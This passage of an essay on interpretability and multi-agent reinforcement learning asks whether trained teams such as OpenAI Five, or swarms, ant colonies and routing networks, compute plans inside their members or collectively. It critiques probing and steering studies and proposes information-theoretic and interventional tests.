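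The researchers chose a threshold on 4,000 games and tested the decoders on 1,000 others in which the system played against itself. They concluded that the agents plan objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They also ran the decoders on the games against the world champions. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

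The figure of 90 seconds needs some care because a decoder's output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will come. A certain attack in 90 seconds and a 60% chance of one in 30 seconds both give about 0.47. The lead times also come from the earliest correct prediction of each event, so a decoder that signals readily will tend to get long lead times, although its false alarms lower its F1 score.

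A bigger problem is that the decoders also predicted events that no hero could have been planning. They predicted which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy, and these predictions kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000 of the network, whereas predictions of the team's own objectives had reached their best by version 10,000. Other decoders predicted the hero's death. In one sequence the hero escaped after a decoder predicted it would die, which is better described as a failed forecast than as a change of plan. The recurrent state contains forecasts both of what the team will do and of what will be done to it, and a decoder's success does not distinguish between them.

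Predicting a likely event is weaker than planning it, because the event can be likely for reasons unrelated to any plan. Suppose five heroes stand beside a damaged tower and the nearest defender is far away. The tower will probably fall within a minute, and anyone who can see the map can predict this. Berner and colleagues note that even inexperienced spectators can use simple heuristics to judge which team is ahead. They also ask whether the agent plans to attack the tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. If the heroes always attacked the weakest target within reach, the tower's fall would be as predictable as if they had chosen the tower a minute earlier.

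Raiman and colleagues could have separated these possibilities by training the same decoders on the raw observations, or by editing a hero's state to encode a different tower, but they report neither test. They compared decoders on networks from different stages of training and found that the decoders could make predictions earlier when the network had trained longer. Training evidently made the future easier to read from the state, but a network that had only learned to judge a situation better would show the same improvement.

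The predictions differed between heroes, which is mild evidence that the heroes have plans. Each building decoder predicts whether its own hero will help destroy the building. In the first game against the champions, the decoders sometimes predicted that one or two heroes would not take part, and those heroes turned out to be busy elsewhere on the map. A hero's role can therefore be read from its state. However, a hero's inputs include its location, and a hero on the far side of the map is unlikely to join an attack that is about to start, so the decoders may be using location rather than a plan.

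Raiman and colleagues expected to find plans in the recurrent state because they regarded it as one of the few things that could keep a hero's actions consistent over long stretches of a game. The game itself can also keep actions consistent, because heroes stay where they walked, towers stay damaged, and every copy of the network observes this again at each step. A hero halfway to a tower can continue because that tower is now the closest target, even if the network has kept no record of choosing it.

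Another argument for long-term planning comes from how Berner and colleagues trained the system. They express the discount factor as a horizon in game time

$$H=\frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the length of a step. When they took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones, it won more games, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. Training can therefore select behaviour for consequences many minutes away. This is a fact about training, however, and the resulting behaviour could still be a habit, like listening twice in the tiger problem.

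### Where a teammate is going

If the members of a team work out a plan while they act, each needs some idea of what the others are about to do. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, tested whether a member's network contains this information. Three agents moved around a plane with three landmarks, and the reward favoured having one agent at each landmark and no collisions. Each agent observed 14 numbers, which gave its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. It could not observe its teammates' velocities.

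After training, they recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. At each step, they trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's network which landmark each agent would be covering at the end of the episode. From the first of the network's two hidden layers, the probe predicted a teammate's landmark correctly in 50 to 70% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was above chance at the first step and improved as the episode went on. Probes on the raw observations and on the second hidden layer were less accurate.

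Unlike the OpenAI Five study, this one has a baseline showing that the network computed something, most likely simple geometry. A linear probe can't work out from coordinates which landmark is closest to a teammate, because that requires comparing distances, but a hidden layer can do part of that calculation. An agent that starts beside a landmark will often end up there, which would explain why the probe already succeeded at the first step, when there was no behaviour to interpret. Matiisen and colleagues describe their result as rudimentary intention reading. Distance is a sensible basis for guessing intention, but the network would also encode distances if the agent used them only to avoid collisions. A better baseline would give the probe the distances directly, which would show whether the hidden layer contains anything more.

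The probes predicted a teammate's landmark from the agent's actions only at chance level. An action here is an acceleration in some direction, and a push to the left does not identify a landmark without knowing where the landmarks are. The result therefore does not show that the agent ignored its teammates.

For the decoding results, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the agents' order in every episode so that no agent could learn fixed expectations about a particular partner. Without shuffling, the agents developed favourite landmarks. The researchers give figures for one training run, and other runs showed a similar pattern. The researchers also paired each agent with two scripted partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving only one free.

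| Agent | Landmark it covered when the trained team succeeded (1 / 2 / 3, %) | Success with scripted partners, by which landmark was free (1 / 2 / 3, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 / 25 / 1 | 65 / 42 / 3 |
| 2 | 25 / 75 / 0 | 28 / 75 / 2 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 / 99 | 5 / 2 / 78 |

When agent 3 played with the teammates it was trained with, the team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. Agent 3 did better than this when the third landmark was free and almost always failed when it wasn't, so it apparently went there whatever the others did. The division of landmarks was therefore largely a convention. Agent 3's teammates didn't need to infer its target, and a probe could predict that target almost perfectly by giving the same answer every time.

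Shuffling removed the fixed assignment, so the agents had to use what they could see during the episode. Their success rate was then about the same with trained and scripted partners. Compared with the ordinary agents, three agents sharing one network did much worse with one another but better with scripted partners. Training several alternative versions of each agent helped with trained partners but did not close the gap with scripted ones. So whether a member benefits from representing its teammates' targets depends on how the team was trained.

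These networks have no memory, so an agent can't carry a plan from one step to the next. Its choice of landmark carries over only through its position and velocity. Moving towards a landmark brings the agent closer to it, and the same computation then tends to pick that landmark again. If someone moved the agent to another part of the plane mid-episode, it would act exactly as if it had arrived there in any other way. The network may well represent a target at every step, but it computes that target afresh each time. A rule such as "go to the closest landmark that no teammate is closer to" would be enough to pick the target, and it doesn't involve comparing possible futures.

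### A belief that could be read but not changed

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026), a small pilot published on a personal blog, combined a team, a network with memory and an intervention. It adapted DRC, the Sokoban network, to a grid of 9 by 7 squares. Two agents start in a shared area at the bottom and have to reach separate goals at the top through three corridors. Each knows its own goal but not its partner's, and they lose reward if they collide.

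Cao trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's state which corridor its partner would take. The probe's F1 score was 0.344 before any agent had moved, about what guessing would give, and 0.903 by the fifth step. The chance score at the start rules out that the partner's private goal was leaking into the network or that the partner had a favourite corridor, so the information must have come from watching the partner.

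After five moves on a grid this small, though, the partner's position almost reveals its goal, because the partner may already be inside its corridor or directly below it. A linear probe could easily find a copy of that position in DRC's board-shaped activations. Cao reports no probe trained on the partner's position or on the raw observation, so 0.903 may measure only how well the network records where the partner is, not any inference about where it wants to go. A better test would compare moments when the partner is on the same square but arrived by different routes or has different goals.

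For the intervention, Cao took the probe's direction for a corridor, scaled it to match the size of the network's state and added it to that state during a live episode. The agent's next-action probabilities shifted slightly, but its longer route did not change. Of the three corridor directions, only the right-hand one had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

Cao's explanation is that the probe found a direction that predicts the partner's corridor but is different from the one the policy uses. This is plausible, and the Sokoban probe for the next box failed in much the same way, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The agent sees its partner again at the next step, so a false belief about where the partner is heading may not last. The agent also has its own assigned goal, which largely determines its corridor, so even a fully convincing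 belief about the partner might only need to change whether the agent waits briefly to avoid a collision. If so, the experiment should have measured waiting and collisions when the agents' paths cross, rather than changes of route.

Both agents also used the same weights. Cao considers this a serious confound, because a network that has learned to pursue a corridor itself may reuse that machinery when it processes its partner. The score was at chance before the first move, which limits this worry. Shared weights can encode how an agent with a given goal behaves, but the network must still observe something to identify its partner's current goal. Cao plans to train the agents with separate weights, which would show how much of the representation depends on sharing them.

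The attempts to scale up failed. When Cao trained two agents on ordinary Sokoban levels, one solved the puzzle and the other stood in a corner. A team like that may include a planner, but it has no joint plan to find. The next attempt used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The available agents compressed the whole board into 64 numbers before the recurrent part of the network, so there was no longer a separate set of activations for each square. Adding the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but it was impossible to tell whether the agent now had a false belief about a dish, and if so, which dish or who was holding it. The post mentions no random control for this test.

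### Teams that receive their goal

Some designs avoid the search for a goal by giving it to every member. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, trained teams in which a member's policy has the form

$$\pi(a_i\mid o_i,g)$$

where $o_i$ is what member $i$ observes and $g$ is an outcome for the team as a whole. During training, a critic learns to estimate how likely the team is to reach $g$ after one member takes a particular action. It does this by placing each pair of observation and action near the goals that the team later reached, and far from randomly chosen ones. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic places close to the goal. The team can learn from failures, because whatever state it ended up in counts as an example of how to reach that state.

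In one of their tasks, four agents control a robot shaped like an ant, one agent for each leg, and $g$ is a point up to ten metres away. The robot consistently reached the points it was given. Changing $g$ changes where the robot walks, so this amounts to an intervention on the goal, made through the input rather than the internal state. It shows that the team uses the goal, but it doesn't quite show that every leg does, since some legs might steer while the others only keep the robot walking.

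In their StarCraft tasks, by contrast, every battle has the same goal, which is to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. Because this input is constant, a member can't learn anything about the current battle from it, and a probe would have no different goals to distinguish. The teams still did well. When teams were rewarded only for winning, the new method won about three times as often as a standard one in one of five scenarios. In the other four, it was the only one of the three methods compared that won any battles.

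The StarCraft teams improved over millions of training steps, in a sequence that also looks like a plan unfolding. At first the agents ran away, later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies, and by the end they moved together and concentrated their fire on one target. They also specialised by type of unit, although they shared their weights. These are changes in the policy during training, so they are little evidence of what happens inside a member during one battle.

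Nimonkar and colleagues define the policy as depending on the current observation and the goal, with no memory of earlier steps. A member can therefore be given the goal throughout the episode without storing any plan for reaching it. Much of the looking ahead happened in training, when the critic learned which actions tend to lead to which outcomes.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design that gives members something closer to a plan. The agent that can see the most others becomes the commander of those it sees. It picks a "joint intention" from a small set of codes, and each agent in its group chooses its actions based on that code and its own history. The motivating example is a hunt in which an agent that attacks alone is penalized, so each agent holds back unless it knows the others will attack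 too.

Nobody defines the codes in advance. Training gives them meaning by increasing the mutual information

$$I(z;\ o_{t+1}\mid o_t)$$

where $z$ is the code and $o_t$ is what the commander observes at step $t$. A code thus comes to stand for a particular change in the commander's surroundings. The followers' actions depend on the code by design, and the commander is a genuine leader in the sense that the others act on its choice. However, the change in question takes a single step, and the system picks a new code, and possibly a new commander, at every step. Whatever keeps the group on course for longer must come from somewhere else, such as the commander's policy reacting sensibly to each new situation.

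### From a decodable future to a plan

Suppose a decoder reads from one hero's state, $h_i$, that the team is going to take a certain tower. If $e$ is the fall of the tower, then the decoder has shown that

$$P(e\mid h_i)\neq P(e)$$

This can be true because the state of the game affects both the hero's network and the tower's chances. It can also be true because the hero sees four teammates heading for the tower. In neither case does the hero's state need to have any influence on what happens. For the state to matter, changing it has to make a difference:

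$$P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(h_i=h'))\neq P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(h_i=h))$$

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets the state while everything else starts out the same. The first formula does not imply the second, so "decodable in a member" does not establish "the member plans". The Capture the Flag, OpenAI Five and landmark studies establish the first formula but do not test the second. Cao tested something like the second for a belief about a partner and mostly found no effect.

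As in Sokoban, the edit has to redirect the hero to the particular target it encodes, not just change the outcome. Even then, the hero may be using a forecast without having a plan. For example, a hero that retreats because it expects one of its own towers to fall is using a forecast, but the tower's fall is not its goal. A hero that does treat a tower as its target may do so out of habit. To show planning, the experimenters would need evidence that the network works out where different actions lead, as the Sokoban network does with its competing paths.

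Such experiments are feasible. Steering activations had already made a single agent favour different goals, and in 2025 Poupart and colleagues proposed that it could help distribute goals among the members of a swarm. Grupen's capture-the-flag experiment had already overwritten agents' concepts, but these described the current positions of flags and players, not an outcome to be reached.

The results of an edit are also harder to interpret in a team than in Sokoban. If an experimenter changed one hero's target and the other four carried on, the tower might still fall even if the edited hero had held a real plan, so the experimenter would have to watch what that hero does as well as whether the team succeeds. If all five changed course, the edited hero might be their leader, or the others might be reacting to where it goes. If nothing changed until the experimenter edited all five, the plan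 might exist only in the team as a whole. But with inputs as similar as those in OpenAI Five, each hero could equally have its own complete copy of the plan, and seeing four unedited teammates could be enough to return a single edited hero to the original target.

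## What counts as a plan computed by a whole population

Even if experimenters examined every member of a team and found no plan, the team might only be following a fixed convention, so the distributed account needs evidence of its own. A working definition of a plan computed by the members' interaction has three conditions, each of which suggests a test:

*Reading:* an observer can read the plan from the joint state, but not from the internal state of any single member.

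*Interruption:* interrupting the members' interaction while the plan is forming changes the plan, and their behaviour changes with it.

*Comparison:* the interaction compares alternative courses of action by where they lead several steps ahead.

If $Z$ is the plan and $m_1,\dots,m_n$ are the members' internal states, the reading test requires

$$H(Z\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)=0\quad\text{and}\quad H(Z\mid m_i)>0\ \text{ for every member } i$$

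Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the plan in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In a real experiment, the first quantity would only come close to zero.

A team fails the reading test if it has a leader or if every member holds the whole plan. A team whose members hold matching pieces of a convention can pass it, but then no plan is forming that an interruption could change. The comparison test is included because a group can pass the other two by reacting to the present without looking ahead.

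### Five robots and an exit

In a simple example, five robots, A to E, stand at junctions in a building and direct people to the exit. Passages always connect A with B, A with C, and D with E. Two other passages connect either B with D and C with E, or B with E and C with D. The exit is beside either D or E. The four possible layouts are equally likely, and no robot has a map.

Each robot stores one number, its distance to the exit in steps. In every round it hears the numbers of the robots at the other ends of its passages, but not their names, and replaces its own number with one plus the smallest of them:

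$$d_i \leftarrow 1+\min_{k\in N(i)} d_k$$

$N(i)$ stands for the neighbours of robot $i$, and the exit counts as a neighbour whose number is always 0. The robot then points people down the passage with the smallest number.

The table below is for the layout where B connects to D, C connects to E, and the exit is beside D. A dash means a robot has no number yet. After round 4, someone closes the passage between B and D.

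| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Route from A that the numbers give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | – | None |
| 1 | – | – | – | 1 | – | None |
| 2 | – | 2 | – | 1 | 2 | A–B–D–exit |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A–B–D–exit |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A–B–D–exit |
| 5 (B–D now closed) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A–C–E–D–exit |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A–C–E–D–exit |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A–C–E–D–exit |

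The robots collectively compare whole routes through the update rule, although each robot compares only a few numbers. In round 4, A receives 2 from B and 3 from C, so the route through B takes three steps and the route through C takes four. A has neither route in full. B's 2 is the length of the best route onward from B, which B calculated from D's number, and C's 3 is the length of the best route onward from C.

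For the reading test, the settled numbers in all four layouts matter:

| Variable passages | Exit beside | A | B | C | D | E | Shortest route from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–D and C–E | D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A–B–D–exit |
| B–E and C–D | D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | A–C–D–exit |
| B–D and C–E | E | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A–C–E–exit |
| B–E and C–D | E | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A–B–E–exit |

There are four possible routes, so identifying the right one takes two bits. A's number is always 3, so it carries no information about the route. An observer can tell from B's number only whether the route starts through B or C, and from D's number only whether it ends at D or E. All five numbers together identify the route. A single robot couldn't identify it even if it remembered every number it had heard. D, for example, hears the same sequence whether its variable passage leads to B or to C.

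Suppose someone interrupts the interaction by jamming B's messages to A from the start, but leaves the passages open. A then receives only C's 3, stores 4 and sends people the long way round, although the building and the robots' rule haven't changed. The result depends on when the interruption happens. If the robots instead stop updating after round 4 and keep pointing the same way, people still take the shortest route, and the fault appears only when a passage closes.

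The plan can also be wrong, for example if someone locks the exit. The robots then keep adding one to each other's outdated numbers, which rise without limit while people walk from junction to junction. Each robot still applies its rule correctly, so the mistake is in the robots' joint state.

No robot represents where the exit is either, except in the limited sense that the robot next to the exit stores a 1. A's number resembles a value estimate because it stays at 3 when the exit moves from D to E.

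### The same method in real networks

Computer networks use this method to find routes for data. Malkin (1998), in *RIP Version 2*, specifies a routing protocol based on it and dates its use to the early days of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Links can have different weights, so the rule adds the link's weight instead of one. Living Internet's *Routing Information Protocol (RIP)* credits Bertsekas and Gallager with the proof that the numbers converge to the best distances. Routers store slightly more than the robots do. According to LibreTexts' *Distance Vector Routing Update Algorithm*, a router stores the next stop as well as the distance for each destination. It therefore holds the goal and the first step of the route, but not the rest.

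Nobody trained the robots or these routers, but there is a version that learns by reinforcement. In Q-routing, as *Machine Learning Applications in the Routing in Computer Networks* (2021) describes it, each router learns to estimate how long a packet will take to reach its destination through each neighbour. When router $x$ passes a packet for destination $d$ to neighbour $y$, the neighbour replies with its own best estimate, and $x$ moves its estimate towards

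$$\zeta+\min_z Q_y(d,z)$$

where $\zeta$ is the time the packet spent waiting at $x$ and travelling to $y$, and $Q_y(d,z)$ is $y$'s estimate for sending it on through $z$. *Reinforcing Reachable Routes* classes this as an asynchronous version of the distance-passing algorithm, without a guarantee of finding the shortest path. It can also be slow to adapt. *Toward Packet Routing with Fully-distributed Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a simulation in which packets suddenly arrived every 0.7 milliseconds instead of every 1.0, and Q-routing had trouble settling on a new policy.

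Q-routing is a trained population whose members look ahead by using one another's estimates. But it learns and plans in the same process, because those estimates keep changing as packets move. If an engineer froze the estimates, the routers would still deliver packets well in familiar traffic, but they would be carrying out a stored policy. A team with fixed weights has to compute any joint plan in its activations and messages, as the robots do in their numbers.

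### A turntable that nobody plans to turn

Two agents can each flip a turntable that has two positions, 0 and 1, and starts at 0. Each agent sees a private random bit and flips the turntable if the bit is 1. The goal position is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Two flips cancel out, so the turntable always ends up in the goal position.

The agents' knowledge of the goal can be expressed as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

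$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Before the agents see their bits, there is one bit of uncertainty about the goal position. An agent that sees a 1 still doesn't know whether its partner has the same bit, so the goal is as uncertain as before. Each agent alone therefore has 0 bits of information about the goal, while the pair together has 1.

No planning happens in the turntable example. The agents exchange no information, and each follows a table with two rows. Yet if the goal position counts as the plan, the turntable passes the reading test more cleanly than the robots do, since some of the robots store half the route. Stopping one agent from flipping makes the final position wrong whenever that agent's bit is 1, but it doesn't change the bits or what the other agent does. The turntable computes the exclusive-or, because two flips return it to its original position. Neither agent looks at the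 turntable before acting, so they also aren't coordinating by responding to each other's changes to the environment.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use the exclusive-or to introduce synergy. They divide the information that several sources carry about a target into parts. For two sources,

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

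Redundancy (Red) is information that either source provides by itself, unique information (Un) comes from only one of them, and synergy (Syn) is available only from both together. The information a source provides by itself is its unique information plus the redundancy. If both agents knew the goal position, the pair would have one bit of redundancy. If only one of them knew it, that agent would have one bit of unique information. The turntable agents have one bit of synergy and nothing else. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) gives a circuit that has both one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. The turntable team would have the same mixture if the goal also included a choice of room and both agents knew the room.

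Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. The turntable team meets this condition. Riedl and Rosas don't offer it as a test of planning, and it can't be one, because synergy describes only how information is divided among the sources. The synergy would be the same if two strangers tossed coins in separate rooms and the outcome of interest was whether the coins matched.

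Synergy is also not clearly necessary for planning. In the robots' network, B's number and D's number each provide one bit about the route, one about how it starts and the other about how it ends. Together they provide both bits, so it seems natural to say that each has one bit of unique information and that there is no synergy. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) distinguishes sources that provide the same amount of information from sources that provide the same information.

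Williams and Beer's own measure gives a different answer. For each possible outcome, it finds the smallest amount of information that any source provides, and then averages these amounts to get the redundancy:

$$I_{\min}=\sum_{z}p(z)\,\min_i I(Z=z;X_i)$$

Each route has a probability of 1/4. B's number and D's number each raise the probability of the right one to 1/2, which is worth one bit. The minimum is one bit for every route, so the two robots' information counts as fully redundant under this measure. That leaves one of the two total bits as synergy. The simpler measure that Riedl and Rosas use in their examples, the smaller of the two sources' mutual information, gives the same result. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which measure to use, or how to choose the parts, the target and the timescale. They also note that the full decomposition becomes intractable with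 six or more sources. Researchers have already measured synergy in groups of language models, where the result can also depend on these choices.

### Fish that find the dark together

Biologists have studied groups that solve problems their members can't solve alone. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, explain such abilities by comparing the resources of a group with those of an individual. A group takes in everything its members sense, and it can process information through their interactions as well as inside each of them. Its possible states are

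$$S_c\times\prod_i S_i$$

where $S_i$ is the set of states that member $i$ can be in, and $S_c$ covers how the members are arranged. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the group. Using these resources is harder for a group, since one pigeon's brain can't directly work on what another pigeon remembers.

Their main example of a problem that individuals can't solve is how golden shiners, small fish that prefer dark water, find it. *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups* (Berdahl, Torney and colleagues, 2013) studied this behaviour. According to Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013), groups of 1 to 256 fish swam in tanks with a moving pattern of light that was dark in the centre and bright at the edges. Each fish swam faster in brighter light, but on its own it did not necessarily turn towards the dark. Groups followed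 the dark area easily. When one side of a shoal reaches darker water, it slows down, and the fish on the faster side are drawn towards their neighbours, so the whole shoal turns towards it.

Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that the shoal represents the light gradient, the direction in which the light changes, while each fish represents only the light where it is. This is a reasonable description, because the differences in speed across the shoal carry information about the gradient and also turn the shoal. The shoal passes the reading test, with the gradient in place of a plan. It also passes the interruption test, because fish that lose contact with the others can no longer follow the gradient. But it fails the comparison test, so it senses and steers collectively without planning. It turns towards water that is darker now, and nothing in the mechanism would make it cross a bright strip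 to reach a darker area beyond.

Another species shows how little the behaviour of a group reveals about its mechanism. Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, projected similar light patterns onto a tank and filmed schools of 16 to 128 shiners or rummy-nose tetras. They compared each fish's acceleration with two directions, one towards its neighbours and one towards the dark. The shiners' accelerations matched the direction of their neighbours better, and the tetras' matched the direction of the dark. Both species found dark water, and the tetras did so better, apparently because each tetra can sense the gradient for itself. These are correlations, but a simulation supports them. In it, a fish's direction is

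$$\mathbf d=\hat{\mathbf d}_{\text{social}}+w\,\hat{\mathbf d}_{\text{environmental}}$$

and $w$ sets how much weight the fish gives to its own sense of the gradient. With $w=0$ the model reduces to the shiners' mechanism, and raising $w$ improves the group's tracking.

The two shiner studies disagree about the effect of group size. The Princeton researchers found that larger groups did much better, but Puckett and colleagues found no significant effect. They suggest this may be because their shiners were slightly bigger, so a large school did not fit inside the dark spot.

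Ants choosing a new nest come closer to planning. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, a scout that finds a good site recruits other ants, more vigorously the better it judges the site to be. The recruits inspect the site and recruit in turn. This happens for several sites at once until one has attracted a certain number of ants, the quorum, and these ants then carry the others there. An ant can contribute to the colony's comparison of sites after seeing only one. But when one site is clearly better, single ants choose more reliably than colonies, because a colony can amplify early mistakes.

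The colony compares the quality of destinations but does not work out a sequence of actions in advance. Before the quorum, this comparison is spread over many ants. Afterwards, each ant that carries others knows where it is going, so an experimenter who examined the ants only at that stage might conclude that individuals had made the choice. Pilgrim and colleagues speculate that groups might even reason about outcomes that never happened, with different members representing different possibilities.

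### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define group agency by prediction. A group is a collective agent if one can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. To make this precise, they use two causal models, a detailed one with a variable for each part of the system and a simpler one that can replace several parts with a single decision-maker. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if it also predicts what happens after interventions:

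$$P_{\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big)=P^{*}_{\,\omega(y)}\big(V^{*}\big)$$

On the left, someone applies intervention $y$ to the detailed model and uses $\tau$ to translate the resulting values $V$ into the terms of the simpler model. On the right, they use $\omega$ to translate the intervention itself, then run the simpler model with the translated intervention. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

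Their main example is the pairing of an actor with a critic, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use. The actor chooses the action for which the critic predicts the most reward, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither of them maximises the reward itself. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.9, and otherwise the system ends up in state 0. Reward arrives with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.6 in state 1. An accurate critic predicts

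$$0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.20\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.6=0.55$$

for the two actions, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the predictions become 0.50 and 0.15, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of these probabilities, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction.

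The simpler model contains no critic, however, so we can't use it to tell where in the system the prediction takes place. It would be just as valid if the actor worked out the expected reward by itself. Similarly, suppose a sixth robot had a map, calculated all the distances and sent each of the other five its number. Once the numbers had settled, the five robots would point people down the same passages as before, and the same one-agent model would describe both systems. But the plan would now be inside one member, and we could find that out only by examining the members.

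A shared reward does not guarantee group agency either, since a team whose members all want the same thing can still fail to behave like one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each receive 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and nothing if they choose differently. Once both have settled on option 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick option 1 for both.

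This definition also concerns how policies adapt when the rules of the environment change. In the example, the critic revises its predictions and the actor revises its choice after the rewards are swapped, whereas a trained team with fixed weights does neither. An agent is non-trivial if its policy differs between some situations. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that parts whose policies never respond to changes in the rules can't form a non-trivial agent, provided the simpler model keeps enough detail about the agent's inputs. The robots use the same rule in every layout. If that rule counts as their policy, they may not be a collective agent in this sense, even though they replan whenever a passage closes. The definition suits questions about what a group's training makes it pursue, but it doesn't settle whether the group computes a plan during an episode.

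### Whether every team can pass for a planner

If any coordinated team can be redescribed as one planner with several bodies, calling its plan distributed adds nothing. The turntable pair, for instance, behaves exactly like a single planner that sees both bits, considers both positions and picks the right one. Jørgensen and colleagues accept part of this objection, since in their framework, as in Abel and colleagues' argument about single agents, any behaviour counts as rational if every outcome has the same value. Such a description predicts nothing, so they define non-trivial agents separately.

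A description that makes predictions can get them wrong. Suppose the turntable agents see 1 and 0, and someone holds back the agent that saw 1. A planner in control of both bodies would make the other agent flip the turntable, but the real agent saw 0 and does nothing. The one-planner description works better for the robots, because they find another route when a passage closes. It fails when the exit locks, because the robots' numbers start to climb, whereas a planner with a map would notice that there was no way out.

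Jørgensen and colleagues measured such failures in a simulation. They divided 1,000 simulated citizens among five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The baseline predicted that pollution would stay at its original levels. When each country chose the level that was best for its citizens in total, the one-agent model reduced the error by 95.0%. With median voting, it reduced the error by 88.6%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the one-agent model's error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's. Much of that failure must come from the random draw, but it shows that a country can be poorly described as one agent even when its decision is obviously located in a single citizen.

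The objection is right that behaviour doesn't show where a plan is, which is why the reading test uses internal states. But internal states raise a similar problem, because a powerful enough decoder may find a plan in almost any joint state. Suppose each of the five robots had memorised only where its own passages lead and whether it stands beside the exit. Together their memories would contain the whole map, and a decoder could learn to calculate the shortest route from it, but then the decoder would be doing the planning. As with probes on a single network, the experimenter needs a simple decoder and a baseline, which for a team has to include the combined raw observations of all its members.

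Following the joint state over time also helps. In the robots' network, you can tell from the numbers after round 1 only which robot is beside the exit. After round 2 you can read the whole route from A, although the building hasn't changed and the robots have only exchanged numbers.

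## Trained swarms that use the environment as memory

An agent whose network keeps no memory between steps can still act on the past if it can leave information in its environment and read it later. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling explored this idea with learned policies. *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes their approach as creating an external memory and making it part of the agent's input.

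Suppose a cleaning robot without memory works along a corridor of closed doors. It can't tell which rooms it has already cleaned, so it may enter the same one again and again. If it can chalk a mark on a door, training can teach it to mark each door as it leaves and to pass the marked ones. Its policy then chooses an action $a_t$ and something to write, $w_t$:

$$(a_t,w_t)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t,m_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=\mathrm{update}(m_t,w_t)$$

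Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes and $m_t$ is the mark in front of it. In a recurrent network, the vector of activations carried from step to step serves as $m_t$. Unlike that vector, the chalk is outside the robot, so the robot can read it only at the door, anyone can wipe it off, and a second robot can read it too.

If one robot chalks a door in a corridor and a second robot sees the mark and walks on, the two have coordinated, even if they never meet. This is stigmergy, coordination through lasting changes that agents make to their environment. Xu and colleagues credit the concept to the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who introduced it in the 1950s while studying social insects. They divide stigmergy into a medium, a trace in the medium, a condition that triggers a response, and the resulting action, which may leave another trace. In the corridor, these are the door, the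 chalk, seeing the chalk, and walking on.

The five robots that guided people to an exit kept their plan in their internal states and messages. If they had written their distances on the floor instead, an experimenter who recorded only their internal states would have missed the plan. The reading test therefore has to include the environment when a swarm leaves traces in it. It also matters who wrote the traces, because a complete route on a wall is no evidence for the distributed account if one robot worked it out and wrote it there.

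### Two paths and a trail

Two paths lead from an ants' nest to some food, one 10 metres long and the other 20. In each round, each of 100 ants picks a path with odds proportional to the pheromone at the two entrances. It then walks back and forth on that path until it has covered 40 metres, and leaves one unit of pheromone at the entrance after every round trip. An ant on the short path therefore leaves two units per round, and an ant on the long path leaves one. Half of the old pheromone evaporates in each round. If $S$ and $L$ are the amounts on the short and long paths, and $n_S$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of ants, then

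$$S\leftarrow \tfrac12 S+2n_S,\qquad L\leftarrow \tfrac12 L+n_L$$

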